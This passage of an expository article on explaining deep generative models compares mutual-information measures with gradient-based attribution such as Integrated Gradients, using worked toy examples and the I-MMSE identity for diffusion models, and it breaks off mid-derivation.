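# Explaining deep generative models with information theory, and how this compares with gradient-based attribution

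## Background: generative models, bits and gradients

A deep generative model is a neural network that has learned a probability distribution over data and can produce new samples from it. Examples include the language models behind chatbots and systems that generate images from text prompts. Explaining such a model means finding which parts of the input or the network account for its output. Two families of methods for doing this have developed largely separately. Information-theoretic methods treat prompts, hidden layers and outputs as random variables and measure, in bits, how much information one provides about another. Gradient-based attribution scores each input or internal component using the derivative of a chosen output number with respect to it. Both can produce a heat map over an image or a sentence, but the values in the two maps measure different things.

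### How the models produce a sample

All generative models start from the same problem, described in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025). Developers have a finite collection of examples from an unknown distribution, and they adjust the network's parameters until the distribution it defines is close to the unknown one. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over real data, of the log-probability under the true distribution minus the log-probability under the model. Only the second term changes during training, so minimising the divergence amounts to making the training examples as probable as possible under the model. This is difficult because the probabilities of all possible images or texts must add up to one, and for most high-dimensional data nobody can compute the total needed to ensure that. The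 main model types get round this in different ways.

An autoregressive model cuts the data into an ordered sequence and predicts one element at a time. In language the elements are tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the probability of a three-token text is

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂).

Each factor is a proper distribution over the vocabulary, so their product is the exact probability the model assigns to a text, with no further correction. To generate text, the network takes the prompt as input and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the network again. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes each step as, in effect, a classification over the vocabulary with a growing input.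 The dominant architecture is the transformer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe its layers as reading from and adding to a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Attention modules mostly move information between positions, while small feed-forward networks transform it at each position.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder maps a data point x to a distribution over a short vector of latent variables z, meant to capture hidden factors such as the shape or colour of an object, and the decoder maps z back to data. Generation needs only the decoder: the software draws z from a standard Gaussian and decodes it. The exact probability of an image would require an integral over every possible z, so training maximises a lower bound on it instead:

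log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q is the encoder's distribution. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the latent variables close to the Gaussian used later for sampling. Standard VAEs tend to produce blurry images because, where the latent codes of two pictures overlap, the decoder minimizes squared error by outputting something like their average.

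A generative adversarial network (GAN) also starts from a random vector, which a generator network turns into a sample in a single pass. During training, a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish generated samples from real ones, while the generator is trained to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real. The discriminator is not used after training. A GAN does not define an explicit probability density, so a user can draw images from it but cannot look up how probable a given image is. This makes it harder to measure information in bits, because such measures are averages of log-probabilities.

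Diffusion models work by undoing damage. The forward process adds Gaussian noise to real data by degrees until nothing else is left, and a network called the denoiser learns to estimate the clean data, or equivalently the added noise, from the noisy version. In the notation of Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, the noisy version is

x_α = √σ(α) · x + √σ(−α) · ε,

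where ε is the noise, σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). At α = 0 data and noise have equal weight. Sampling begins with pure noise and applies the denoiser over and over, so that coarse structure appears first and detail later; a text prompt enters as an additional input to the denoiser. Many image generators, Stable Diffusion among them, run this process in the compressed space of a separate autoencoder and decode only at the end. A heat map computed there is coarser than the picture a user sees and needs stretching to fit. Information theorists knew the noising step as the Gaussian noise channel long before anyone generated pictures with it, and a theorem about that channel, the I-MMSE identity, links mutual information to the error of the best possible denoiser.

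Whether a variable is an input, an internal variable or an output depends on the type of generative model, and sometimes on how someone is using it. A VAE's latent vector is the input when someone samples new images, but an internal variable when they pass a real photograph through the encoder and decoder.

| Model type | Input | Internal variables | Output | Probability of a given sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
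| Autoregressive | Prompt, plus the tokens generated so far | Activations at each layer and position; attention weights | Distribution over the next token; the finished text | Exact |
| VAE | Latent vector, or a real image for the encoder | Activations of both networks; the latent vector in reconstruction | Image or other data | Lower bound |
| GAN | Random vector | Activations of the generator | Image or other data | Not available |
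| Diffusion | Starting noise and prompt | Partly denoised states; activations of the denoiser | Finished image or text | Bound or approximation |

### Bits

Entropy measures how uncertain a random variable is. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since most tosses hold no surprise. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing a second variable Y reduces that uncertainty on average:

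I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

The last term is the entropy left in X once Y is known. Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, is never negative, and is zero exactly when the two are independent. Barez and colleagues also write it as the KL divergence between the joint distribution p(x, y) and the product p(x)p(y), which measures how far X and Y are from being independent.

Suppose a sender tosses a fair coin and transmits the result over a line that flips it 10% of the time. Before anything arrives, the receiver has 1 bit of uncertainty about the toss. Whichever symbol arrives, the odds are then 90 to 10 that it is correct, and the remaining entropy is 0.1 × log₂(10) + 0.9 × log₂(10/9), or about 0.47 bits. The line therefore carries about 0.53 bits per toss, which is the mutual information between the result sent and the symbol received. This is less than 0.9 bits, even though nine symbols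 in ten are correct, because the receiver does not know which ones are wrong. A line that flips the result half the time carries no information. One that always flips it carries the full bit, because mutual information measures how strongly two variables depend on each other, even if their values never match.

The 0.53 is an average over many tosses. Pointwise information is the contribution of one particular pair,

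i(x; y) = log₂ p(x | y) − log₂ p(x).

When the symbol arrives intact, the pointwise information is log₂(0.9/0.5), about 0.85 bits. When it arrives flipped, the value is log₂(0.1/0.5), about −2.32 bits. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, these values average about 0.53 bits. The negative value means that the observation made the symbol actually sent look less likely than before. Kong and colleagues note that the same can happen with a single image and its caption, although the average over all pairs cannot be negative. They also point out that the definition is not unique, since other quantities have the same average and one of them is never negative. Two papers can therefore report different values of "pointwise information" for the same image.

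Conditional mutual information is what one variable adds when a third is already known:

I(X; Y | C) = H(X | C) − H(X | Y, C).

Let the sender transmit the same toss over a second line, just as unreliable as the first and independent of it. On its own the second line also carries 0.53 bits. To a receiver who already has the first symbol it adds only about 0.21, because much of what it carries is old news. Words in a prompt overlap in the same way, and a word that the rest of the sentence makes obvious may add very little. Conditioning can push the figure up as well. If Y records only whether two independent fair coins X and C agree, then Y alone says nothing about X, but together with C it settles X completely, and the information jumps from 0 to 1 bit. (Papers that use natural logarithms report nats in place of bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

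### Gradients

Gradient-based attribution requires a function F that takes the inputs x₁, …, xₙ and returns a single number, such as the log-probability of one token. The plain gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which that number changes when input i changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Multiplying it by the value of the input gives gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ. The motivation comes from linear models, where the gradient is a feature's coefficient, and the coefficient times the feature's value is exactly what the feature contributes to the result. A saliency map shows such scores over the input, one for each pixel or token.

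Deep networks are not linear, and the local slope can mislead badly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a tiny example. Their function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 its value is 1, all of it owed to x, but the slope is zero and so both the plain gradient and gradient times input give x no credit at all. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a reference input x′, called the baseline, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

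IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In this formula, α is the fraction of the path travelled, from 0 to 1, and is unrelated to noise levels. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying this by the factor in front, which is 2, gives x a score of 1. This illustrates completeness, the property that the scores of all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change in output between the baseline and the real input.

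In practice, a program replaces the integral with a finite sum, which Sundararajan and colleagues expect to take 20 to 300 evaluations of the network. Completeness then holds only approximately. It also assumes that the function is smooth enough to integrate, which is doubtful for some language models. The scores depend on the baseline, which is meant to represent the absence of any signal, for example with a black image or, for text, a set of word vectors filled with zeros.

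Researchers disagree about how far Integrated Gradients follows from first principles. For example, if F returns the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the actual input is (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, which is the one that limits the output. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective, but argue that theirs is the only single-path method that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer new sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies. A user can reasonably rely on completeness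 without believing that the method divides credit in the only fair way.

An attention map shows how much weight an attention module gives to each of the other positions, or to each word of the prompt, when it computes one position. It looks much like a saliency map, but its weights are not derivatives and are not measured in bits. Kong and colleagues caution that attention to a word does not imply that the final output depends on it.

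Both families of methods are older than the models people now apply them to. Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 and studied the Gaussian noise channel in the same work. In 1961, Robert Fano treated pointwise information as more fundamental than its average. In 2005, Guo and colleagues proved the link between the Gaussian channel's information and the error of an optimal denoiser, about a decade before diffusion models appeared. The path integral behind Integrated Gradients comes from economics, where Aumann and Shapley used it in 1974 to divide the cost of a joint project among the participants. Baehrens and colleagues in 2010, and Simonyan and colleagues in 2013, used gradients to explain classifiers. Sundararajan's group combined the path integral with gradient-based explanation in 2017 and tested the method on networks for images, text and chemistry.

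### Why generative models are harder to explain than classifiers

A spam filter outputs one bit. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) puts the output of conventional classifiers at one bit to a few dozen, and that of a generated text or image at thousands to millions. *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) represents an image as an array of height × width × 3 colour values, which comes to 786,432 numbers for a 512 by 512 pixel image. A gradient can be taken of only one number at a time, so gradient-based attribution requires first choosing one of these values or a summary of them, such as the average brightness of a region. Mutual information can take whole images as variables, but a single value for the whole image doesn't show which part of it a given word in the prompt informed.

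The same prompt gives a different picture with different starting noise, so asking why there is a dog in the picture can mean asking why this prompt tends to produce dogs or why this particular run produced one. Fixing the noise can make a diffusion model a deterministic function of its prompt, which lets gradients address the second question. The first question is about the distribution of pictures, which is better suited to measurement in bits. In text generation, the model draws each token at random from a vocabulary, and this discrete choice has no derivative. Gradient methods therefore usually explain the score the model gave to the token it drew, and leave out the draw itself. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) points out that small changes of wording can lead to significantly different outputs. A gradient measured at one prompt may therefore reveal little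 about the model's behaviour on similar prompts.

Generative models also produce their output in many steps, each feeding the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) illustrates how this affects attribution with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When Integrated Gradients is used to explain "noir" and every preceding token can receive credit, most of it goes to "Le chien est", the model's own words. When those words are held fixed and only the prompt can receive credit, it goes to "black". The model, prompt, translation and method are the same in both cases, and only the set of tokens that can receive credit differs. The effect also appeared across 120 factual questions put to the language model OLMoE-1B-7B, where the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%.

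Reading the 29% as a sign that the prompt hardly mattered would be what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. The mistake matters in practice when, for example, a model invents a fact in a summary. Credit to the model's own earlier words suggests a fault in how it generates text, while credit computed over the source document alone may suggest a misleading passage there, and these problems need different fixes.

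Diffusion language models fill in a masked or noisy text over many steps, so they have no next token to explain. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", one can ask which words of the prompt led to "Paris", at which denoising step the model settled on it, or what shaped an intermediate state. Methods for answering these questions are recent. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes attribution to tokens across both layers and denoising steps as an open problem, and extends Integrated Gradients to address it.

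Nguyen proposes that anyone who publishes attribution scores should also state five things: the model score under study, what stays fixed, which output is being explained, the process that generated that output, and which features may receive credit. He wrote the list for attribution in language models, but most of it also applies to measurements in bits. A mutual information figure is likewise meaningless unless we know which two variables it relates and what the calculation treated as already known.

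## Choosing the question: how much one thing tells about another, or how strongly the output reacts

The question of which words in a prompt mattered can mean several things, so a measurement in bits and a gradient can give opposite answers without either being wrong. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates these meanings by what a score of zero would imply. Zero mutual information means that the input and the output are independent. Zero conditional mutual information, given all the other inputs, means that the input adds no information about the output beyond what the others provide. A zero gradient means that the output has no slope in that input at one particular point. Zero causal effect means that intervening to set the input to any value leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. Four cases small enough to work by hand show that a single input can score zero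 in one of these senses and high in another.

### Four small cases

In each case the network is a formula with one or two inputs. The inputs take only a few values, but the formula is defined for all real numbers because a gradient can only be computed if the function is also defined between those values.

Let X₁ be a fair coin toss recorded as 0 or 1, let X₂ be an exact copy of it, and let the network be f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The gradient is (1, 0) everywhere, and Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) also gives (1, 0), because the network doesn't use its second input. Mutual information is the same for both inputs. The output Y has an entropy of 1 bit and either input determines it, so I(X₁; Y) = I(X₂; Y) = 1 bit. Once one input is known, the other adds no information about Y, so I(X₂; Y | X₁) = I(X₁; Y | X₂) = 0. Conditional information therefore doesn't show which input the network uses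 either.

The network f = x₂, with gradient (0, 1), would produce the same output on every input that occurs. So would f = ½x₁ + ½x₂, with gradient (½, ½), a variant that Raskutti and colleagues discuss. The three networks can't be distinguished by any measurement on the data, because they differ only on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur. Prompts often come close to this, for example when "snowy" and "winter" nearly always appear together.

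*MCIR* (2026) bases its importance score on conditional information and treats it as desirable that exactly redundant inputs score zero. This suits someone who wants to drop surplus inputs one at a time, but zero scores for both copies of an input don't justify dropping both. In simulations with pairs of near-duplicates, Raskutti and colleagues found that removing one input at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy gave little importance to any of the inputs that produced the output. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to both members of each pair, which matched the formula for the output because it used both.

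Now let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let the output be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This function is exclusive or (XOR), which can be written as f = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Negation works much like this in language: "good" and "not bad" are praise, "bad" and "not good" are criticism, and if all four are equally common, you can't infer the verdict from the adjective alone or from the presence of "not" alone. In XOR, each input alone carries 0 bits about the output, but it carries 1 bit once the other is known. The single-input figures add up to 0 bits here and 2 bits for the duplicates, although the inputs jointly carry 1 bit in both cases. Partial information decomposition was designed to resolve this mismatch.

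The derivative of XOR with respect to x₁ is 1 − 2x₂, so the gradient at (1, 1) is (−1, −1), which correctly indicates that lowering either input alone raises the output. Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) moves both inputs together, with x₁ = x₂ = α. Along this path, each derivative is 1 − 2α, which falls from 1 to −1 and integrates to zero, so the scores are (0, 0). Completeness holds because f is 0 at both ends, but a reader could easily take these zeros to mean that the inputs do not matter. With (1, 0) as the baseline, the scores would be (0, −1).

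Changing the baseline does not remove the difficulty. One possible requirement is that the scores of any group of inputs add up to the change in output caused by removing the group. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the attribution methods it covers can meet this requirement for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly. For example, with XOR at (1, 1), setting either input to 0 raises the output by 1, so each input would need a score of −1. But setting both to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so the two scores would also have to add up to 0.

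The third case is the flat-topped example of Sundararajan and colleagues, f(x) = min(x, 1). At x = 2, its slope is 0 and its Integrated Gradients score is 1. If x is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the output is 0 or 1 and the input determines it, so the information is 1 bit. This agreement depends on the distribution of x, which changes the information but not the Integrated Gradients score at x = 2. If x is 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the information falls to 0.47 bits. If x is always either 1.5 or 2, the output never varies and the information is 0.

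This kind of saturation is common in trained networks. Raskutti and colleagues computed saliency maps for ten images of the digit 0 in a small image classifier. When the classifier was correct and its confidence had levelled off, the plain gradients were close to zero across the whole image, but Integrated Gradients still gave large values because it also added up gradients from earlier on the path.

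Last, take f(x) = x, where x is a fair bit. Suppose a developer records the input in units ten times smaller, so every value becomes ten times larger, and adjusts the network to keep its outputs the same. With u = 10x as the new input, the function is g(u) = u/10, and the slope drops from 1 to 0.1. The input still carries 1 bit of information about the output, because u and x determine each other exactly. Plain gradients are therefore not comparable between inputs on different scales. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients do not change, because the factor of ten cancels.

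Integrated Gradients scores do not change when an input's unit changes, but they can change under other one-to-one relabellings. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are (½, ½). If the network instead receives the cube of x₁ and takes the cube root internally, the input point, baseline and all outputs stay the same, but the scores become (¼, ¾). Mutual information does not change under any one-to-one relabelling.

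| Case | Gradient | Integrated Gradients from zero | Bits from each input alone | Bits from each input given the other | Bits from all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate inputs, at (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| XOR, at (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Saturation, at x = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no other input | 1 |
| f(x) = x, at x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no other input | 1 |
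| The same, input times 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | no other input | 1 |

### Dependence, sensitivity and causal effect

Mutual information measures dependence, which is a property of a joint distribution. In principle, anyone with enough pairs of inputs and outputs can estimate it without seeing the network's weights, which Kong and colleagues count as an advantage for models that outsiders can reach only through an interface. It does not show the direction of an effect, so the networks f = x and f = 1 − x both score 1 bit. Pointwise values can be negative, but a negative value does not mean that a word suppressed something in the picture. An input that the network does not use can still share information with the output, as with the duplicate bits. Mutual information therefore fails a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues set for attribution methods, which is that such an input receive zero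 credit.

A gradient measures how sensitive a function is at a particular point. Computing it requires access to the weights, or at least many queries to the model with slightly altered inputs. It has a sign and needs no data distribution. Its weakness is that it reflects only the function's behaviour very close to that point. Averaging gradients over a dataset covers more points, but positive and negative values can cancel. Over the four equally likely inputs of XOR, the derivative with respect to x₁ is +1 twice and −1 twice, so its average is 0, while the average of its absolute value is 1.

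Raskutti and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an input's gradient is zero throughout the data exactly when its conditional information is zero. The result holds if the output is a deterministic and sufficiently smooth function of the inputs, and each input still varies continuously once the others are known. Generation from text breaks most of these conditions, because words are discrete and overlap in meaning, and the output is random unless someone fixes the noise. Users of a generative model therefore cannot assume that a word with no conditional information has no gradient, or the reverse.

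Causal effect is a third quantity, and *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) shows that neither mutual information nor conditional mutual information measures it in general. Two variables X and Y with a common cause Z share information even if neither affects the other. Conditioning on Z removes this error but can hide a real effect. If X is a copy of Z, then X carries no further information about Y once Z is known, even if X strongly influences Y.

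One remedy is information flow, which is the mutual information between input and output when the input is set by hand to values drawn with their usual frequencies. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) points out that information flow, unlike mutual information, has a direction, and that removing the interventions from its formula gives ordinary mutual information. With the duplicate bits, setting X₁ by hand yields 1 bit and setting X₂ yields 0, which agrees with the gradient. With XOR, setting one input yields 0 bits if the other varies freely and 1 bit if the other stays fixed, so using interventions still requires deciding how to treat the other inputs. Janzing, Balduzzi and their co-authors also find that information flow fails some of their requirements for a measure of causal strength.

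Prompts, at least, are easy to intervene on, because the experimenter types them. Raskutti and colleagues prove that when an input is set purely at random, its mutual information with the output is zero if and only if its causal effect is zero. So a researcher can toss a coin to decide whether to include a word in the prompt, generate an image each time, and measure the mutual information between the coin toss and the images. Any information found this way comes from the word's effect. The same calculation on captions collected from the web would mix that effect with the effects of other words that tend to accompany it. As in the XOR case, though, a word that matters only in combination with others may need to be tested together with them.

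Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish an algorithm's inputs from the real-world quantities they describe. The inputs cause the algorithm's output, whatever causes what in the world. A gradient with respect to an input therefore measures a narrow causal effect, that of a tiny change at one point, but it does not reveal the mechanism. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with identical outputs on all inputs receive identical scores, however differently they compute those outputs. Mutual information reveals even less about mechanism, since it depends only on inputs that occur. Barez and colleagues likewise explain in their survey that attribution identifies which inputs matter but not the computation that links them to the output, and that finding information in a hidden layer shows only that someone can decode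 it. Claims about mechanism need interventions on the internal activations.

### Which distribution to measure

Anyone computing a figure in bits must first decide which inputs and outputs to count and how often each occurs. A related dispute arose over Shapley values, which, like the Shapley–Shubik method, average over every order in which the inputs can be added. The calculation needs stand-in values for the inputs not yet added. The observational version draws them from cases that match the inputs already added, while the interventional version draws them without regard to those inputs, as if someone had set the added ones by hand.

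Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum work through the example of the duplicate bits. When both bits are 1, the output exceeds its average by ½. The observational version gives each input ¼, including the one the network ignores. The interventional version gives ½ to the input the network uses and 0 to the other. They conclude that the interventional version is correct and that attempts to approximate the observational one more closely are a step backwards.

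Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and asked which explanation would help a rejected applicant most. Setting the top-ranked features to their average values reduced the predicted risk far more when the ranking came from the interventional version, because the observational one spread credit to features the model barely used. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model on it. This time the observational ranking recovered more of the true genes, because the model had used only some of the genes in correlated groups.

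In a third example, the observational version assigned importance to body mass index in a model of five-year mortality that did not take it as an input, because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs. This is an error if the aim is to describe the model, but it could help someone looking for a sensitive attribute that a model has picked up indirectly. Chen and colleagues accept that explanations of AI systems should usually be faithful to the model. Their argument against a universal rule still seems right, because the gene example has a legitimate purpose that the interventional version serves less well.

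For a generative model, mutual information can be measured on real data or on the model's own samples. Suppose half of a set of captions contain the word "beach", and the sea is visible in 90% of the photographs with the word and 10% of those without it. The word and the sea then share 0.53 bits, as in the example of the noisy line. That figure describes the photographs, so it is the same for every generator. If a generator ignores the word, its own samples give 0 bits. If it produces the sea for 99% of the beach prompts and 1% of the rest, its samples give 0.92 bits, so it has exaggerated the association.

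We can also mix the two by averaging log₂ p(x | y) − log₂ p(x) over the real photographs but taking the probabilities from the model. For the generator that exaggerates, this comes to 0.32 bits, because the generator assigns a very low probability to the one photograph in ten that breaks the pattern. Kong and colleagues do this with images and captions from COCO, a collection of real photographs, and estimates from the denoiser of a pretrained Stable Diffusion model. The result measures how well the model has captured relationships in real pictures. To explain what the model does when it generates, it is better to use the model's own samples.

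The choice of prompts matters as much. If one prompt in a hundred contains a certain word, the word's presence can provide at most 0.08 bits of information about the image, even if it changes the picture completely. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues distinguish this factual influence from potential influence, which is the channel capacity, or the largest mutual information that any choice of input frequencies could produce. In this example, the capacity would be 1 bit. They prefer the factual figure because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate. Potential influence seems more useful for a safety audit, where the only concern may be a rare trigger phrase. Measuring it means using the word more often than people ordinarily do. If the tester also adds and removes other words independently, some prompts will be ones nobody would write. The model's responses to those may be unrepresentative,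 an objection that Chen and colleagues record against the interventional approach in general.

Gradient methods do not fully avoid this problem. A plain gradient needs only the input being explained, but Integrated Gradients also evaluates the model along a path from a baseline to that input, and the inputs on the path may look nothing like the data. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) tests the effect of this on a function of two inputs with a single bump. The bump was moved in a circle around the origin while the scores were recorded at the fixed point (1, 1). The scores changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to that point, even though the bump was always far from the point itself. The paper's alternative, Reveal-IG, replaces the single inputs on the path with distributions that start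 broad, at a reference based on the data, and narrow towards the real input. This weakens the distortion but does not remove it, and the scores now add up to a change in the model's average output over those distributions.

### Matching the question to the quantity

The table below lists the questions users of generative models most often need to answer, the quantity that fits each question, and the most likely way to misinterpret that quantity.

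| Practical question | Quantity | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Do this word and this visual feature go together in real pictures? | Mutual information over real pairs | Describes the data, even if the model ignores the word |
| Does the model's output vary with this word? | Mutual information between the word and the model's own samples | Credits words that merely accompany the influential one, unless chance decides which prompts contain the word |
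| What does this word add to the rest of the prompt? | Conditional mutual information | Near zero for each of two words that duplicate each other |
| How strongly is this caption tied to this one image? | Pointwise information | Depends on the definition; a negative value does not mean suppression |
| Do two words matter only in combination? | Joint information compared with the information from each word alone | Single-word figures can all be zero |
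| Which small change would raise or lower this output, and how fast? | Gradient | Zero where the output has levelled off; depends on units |
| How does the change from a reference input divide among the inputs? | Integrated Gradients | Opposite effects cancel; depends on the baseline and path |
| What happens if someone deletes or replaces this word? | Intervention on the prompt, with repeated generation | Depends on the replacement and on the rest of the prompt |
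| Does the network use this internal variable to produce the output? | Intervention on the activation | An artificial value may push the network into states it never normally enters |

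## Measuring how many bits a prompt gives about an output

Measuring pointwise information requires two log-probabilities of the same output, one with the prompt and one without it. An autoregressive model returns both directly, but a diffusion model returns only denoised images, so the user has to convert its denoising errors into bits with the I-MMSE identity.

### Subtracting log-probabilities token by token

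For a prompt y and an output x made up of N tokens, the pointwise information is

i(x; y) = Σₙ [log₂ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, y) − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)].

To compute how many bits a prompt gives about an output, the user runs the model over the finished output twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and compares the probabilities of the output's tokens. Suppose a translation model gives "noir" a probability of 0.8 when it has both the English sentence and the words "Le chien est", but 0.05 when it has only the French words. The English sentence then provides log₂(0.8/0.05) = 4 bits about "noir". If "est" has a probability of 0.9 in both runs, the sentence provides 0 bits about that word.

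Each term treats the earlier tokens as known, so if a prompt leads a model to write about Paris, most of the bits fall on the first mention of the city. Later mentions receive few because the earlier text already makes them likely. To measure what a single word of the prompt adds, the user compares runs with and without that word, keeping the rest of the prompt in both.

The probability of an output without a prompt, p(x), is strictly an average over all prompts, Σ p(y) p(x | y). A network given an empty prompt may return a quite different value, especially if its developers rarely trained it with empty prompts. When the list of possible prompts is short, the user can compute the average by running the network once for each prompt. The pointwise information then can't exceed −log₂ p(y), because p(x) is at least p(y) p(x | y). With 1,000 equally likely prompts, this limit is about 10 bits.

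*Ada-TokenCom* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of image compression, ran three autoregressive image models on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-V2, a labelled collection that it kept separate from the training data. A tokenizer turned each picture into a 16 by 16 grid of tokens from a vocabulary of 16,384, and the model predicted them row by row. The study recorded −log₂ of each token's probability, once with the class label (such as "golden retriever") and once with a null label. A good compressor would need roughly that many bits to store the token, so the difference between the two runs is the number of bits the label saves per token. The last column below multiplies that difference by 256 tokens.

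| Model | Bits per token with label | Bits per token without label | Difference per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen-B | 11.42 | 11.54 | 31 bits |
| LlamaGen-L | 11.22 | 11.33 | 28 bits |
| Taming Transformers | 8.09 | 8.37 | 72 bits |

A code that treated all tokens as equally likely would need 14 bits per token. The models need fewer, mainly because some tokens are more common than others and because the preceding tokens help to predict the next one. Tokens near the start of the sequence need the most bits.

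The differences per image are too large to be mutual information. One of 1,000 class labels can carry at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and rounding in the published figures could account for fewer than 3 bits of the excess. The excess probably arises because running the networks without a label is an unfamiliar condition in which they predict poorly. Averaging the probabilities over all 1,000 labels would remove the problem but would take 1,000 runs per image. The figures also don't show that Taming Transformers is the best predictor of images, since it has its own tokenizer and its tokens may be easier to predict.

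### From denoising errors to bits

For diffusion models it is convenient to write the noisy image as x_γ = √γ · x + n, where γ is the SNR and n is standard Gaussian noise. Apart from an overall scale, this is the same as the noisy image x_α introduced earlier, with γ = e^α. Let mmse(γ) be the MMSE, the mean squared error of the best possible denoiser at that noise level. In these terms, the I-MMSE identity of Guo and colleagues is

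d/dγ I(X; X_γ) = ½ mmse(γ),

with information in nats. A rough argument shows where the formula comes from. Raising the SNR by a tiny amount δ is equivalent to receiving one more, very noisy copy of the image. If the variance that remains after the first copy is v, and the variable is Gaussian, the new copy provides ½ ln(1 + δv) nats, which is about ½δv. For such a weak signal only the variance matters, so the result also holds for other distributions. The average remaining variance is the MMSE.

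Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, extend the identity to a second variable Y, which can be a prompt. They apply it once to a denoiser that receives only the noisy image and once to a denoiser that also receives Y. Because the noise is independent of the prompt, Y is related to the noisy image only through the clean one, and the chain rule for mutual information gives

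I(Y; X_γ) = I(X; X_γ) − I(X; X_γ | Y).

The rate at which the left-hand side grows with γ is therefore half the difference between the two errors. At γ = 0 the noisy image is pure noise and the information is zero, while at very high γ the noisy image determines the clean one. Adding up all the growth in between gives

I(X; Y) = ½ ∫₀^∞ [mmse(γ) − mmse(γ | Y)] dγ.

The difference is never negative, because the best denoiser with a prompt can do at least as well as the best one without. Its size at each γ also shows at which noise levels the prompt helps. Pan and colleagues use this to study when a model determines each feature.

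Most text-to-image models can denoise with or without a prompt, because developers replace the prompt with an empty one in a fraction of the training examples. Kong and colleagues therefore needed no further training. They add noise to an image at a randomly chosen level, run the denoiser once with the caption and once with an empty prompt, and compare the squared errors. They repeat this at many noise levels, weight each result by the inverse of how often they sampled that level, average the weighted results, and halve the average. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits. Stable Diffusion predicts the noise instead of the clean image, which multiplies the squared error by γ, but integrating over α instead of γ cancels this factor.

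The same procedure can measure how much information a single word gives about the image. For "object" in "a person holding an object", the user compares the full caption with the same caption with that word left blank. Measuring either a full prompt or a single word requires the denoiser's output at chosen noise levels, so an interface that returns only finished pictures is not enough. For models that work in a compressed space, the result measures information about the compressed image, which equals the information about the original only if the decoder can restore the original exactly.

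### A case with a known answer

Suppose the "image" is a single number X = Y + Z, where Y is the part the prompt specifies and Z is the detail it leaves open. Let Y and Z be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variances of 3 and 1, so that X has a variance of 4. At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of γ, the best denoiser has a mean squared error of 4/(1 + 4γ) without the prompt and 1/(1 + γ) with it, since only Z is then unknown. At an SNR of 1, these errors are 0.8 and 0.5.

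The integral of half the difference, up to a given γ, is

½ [ln(1 + 4γ) − ln(1 + γ)],

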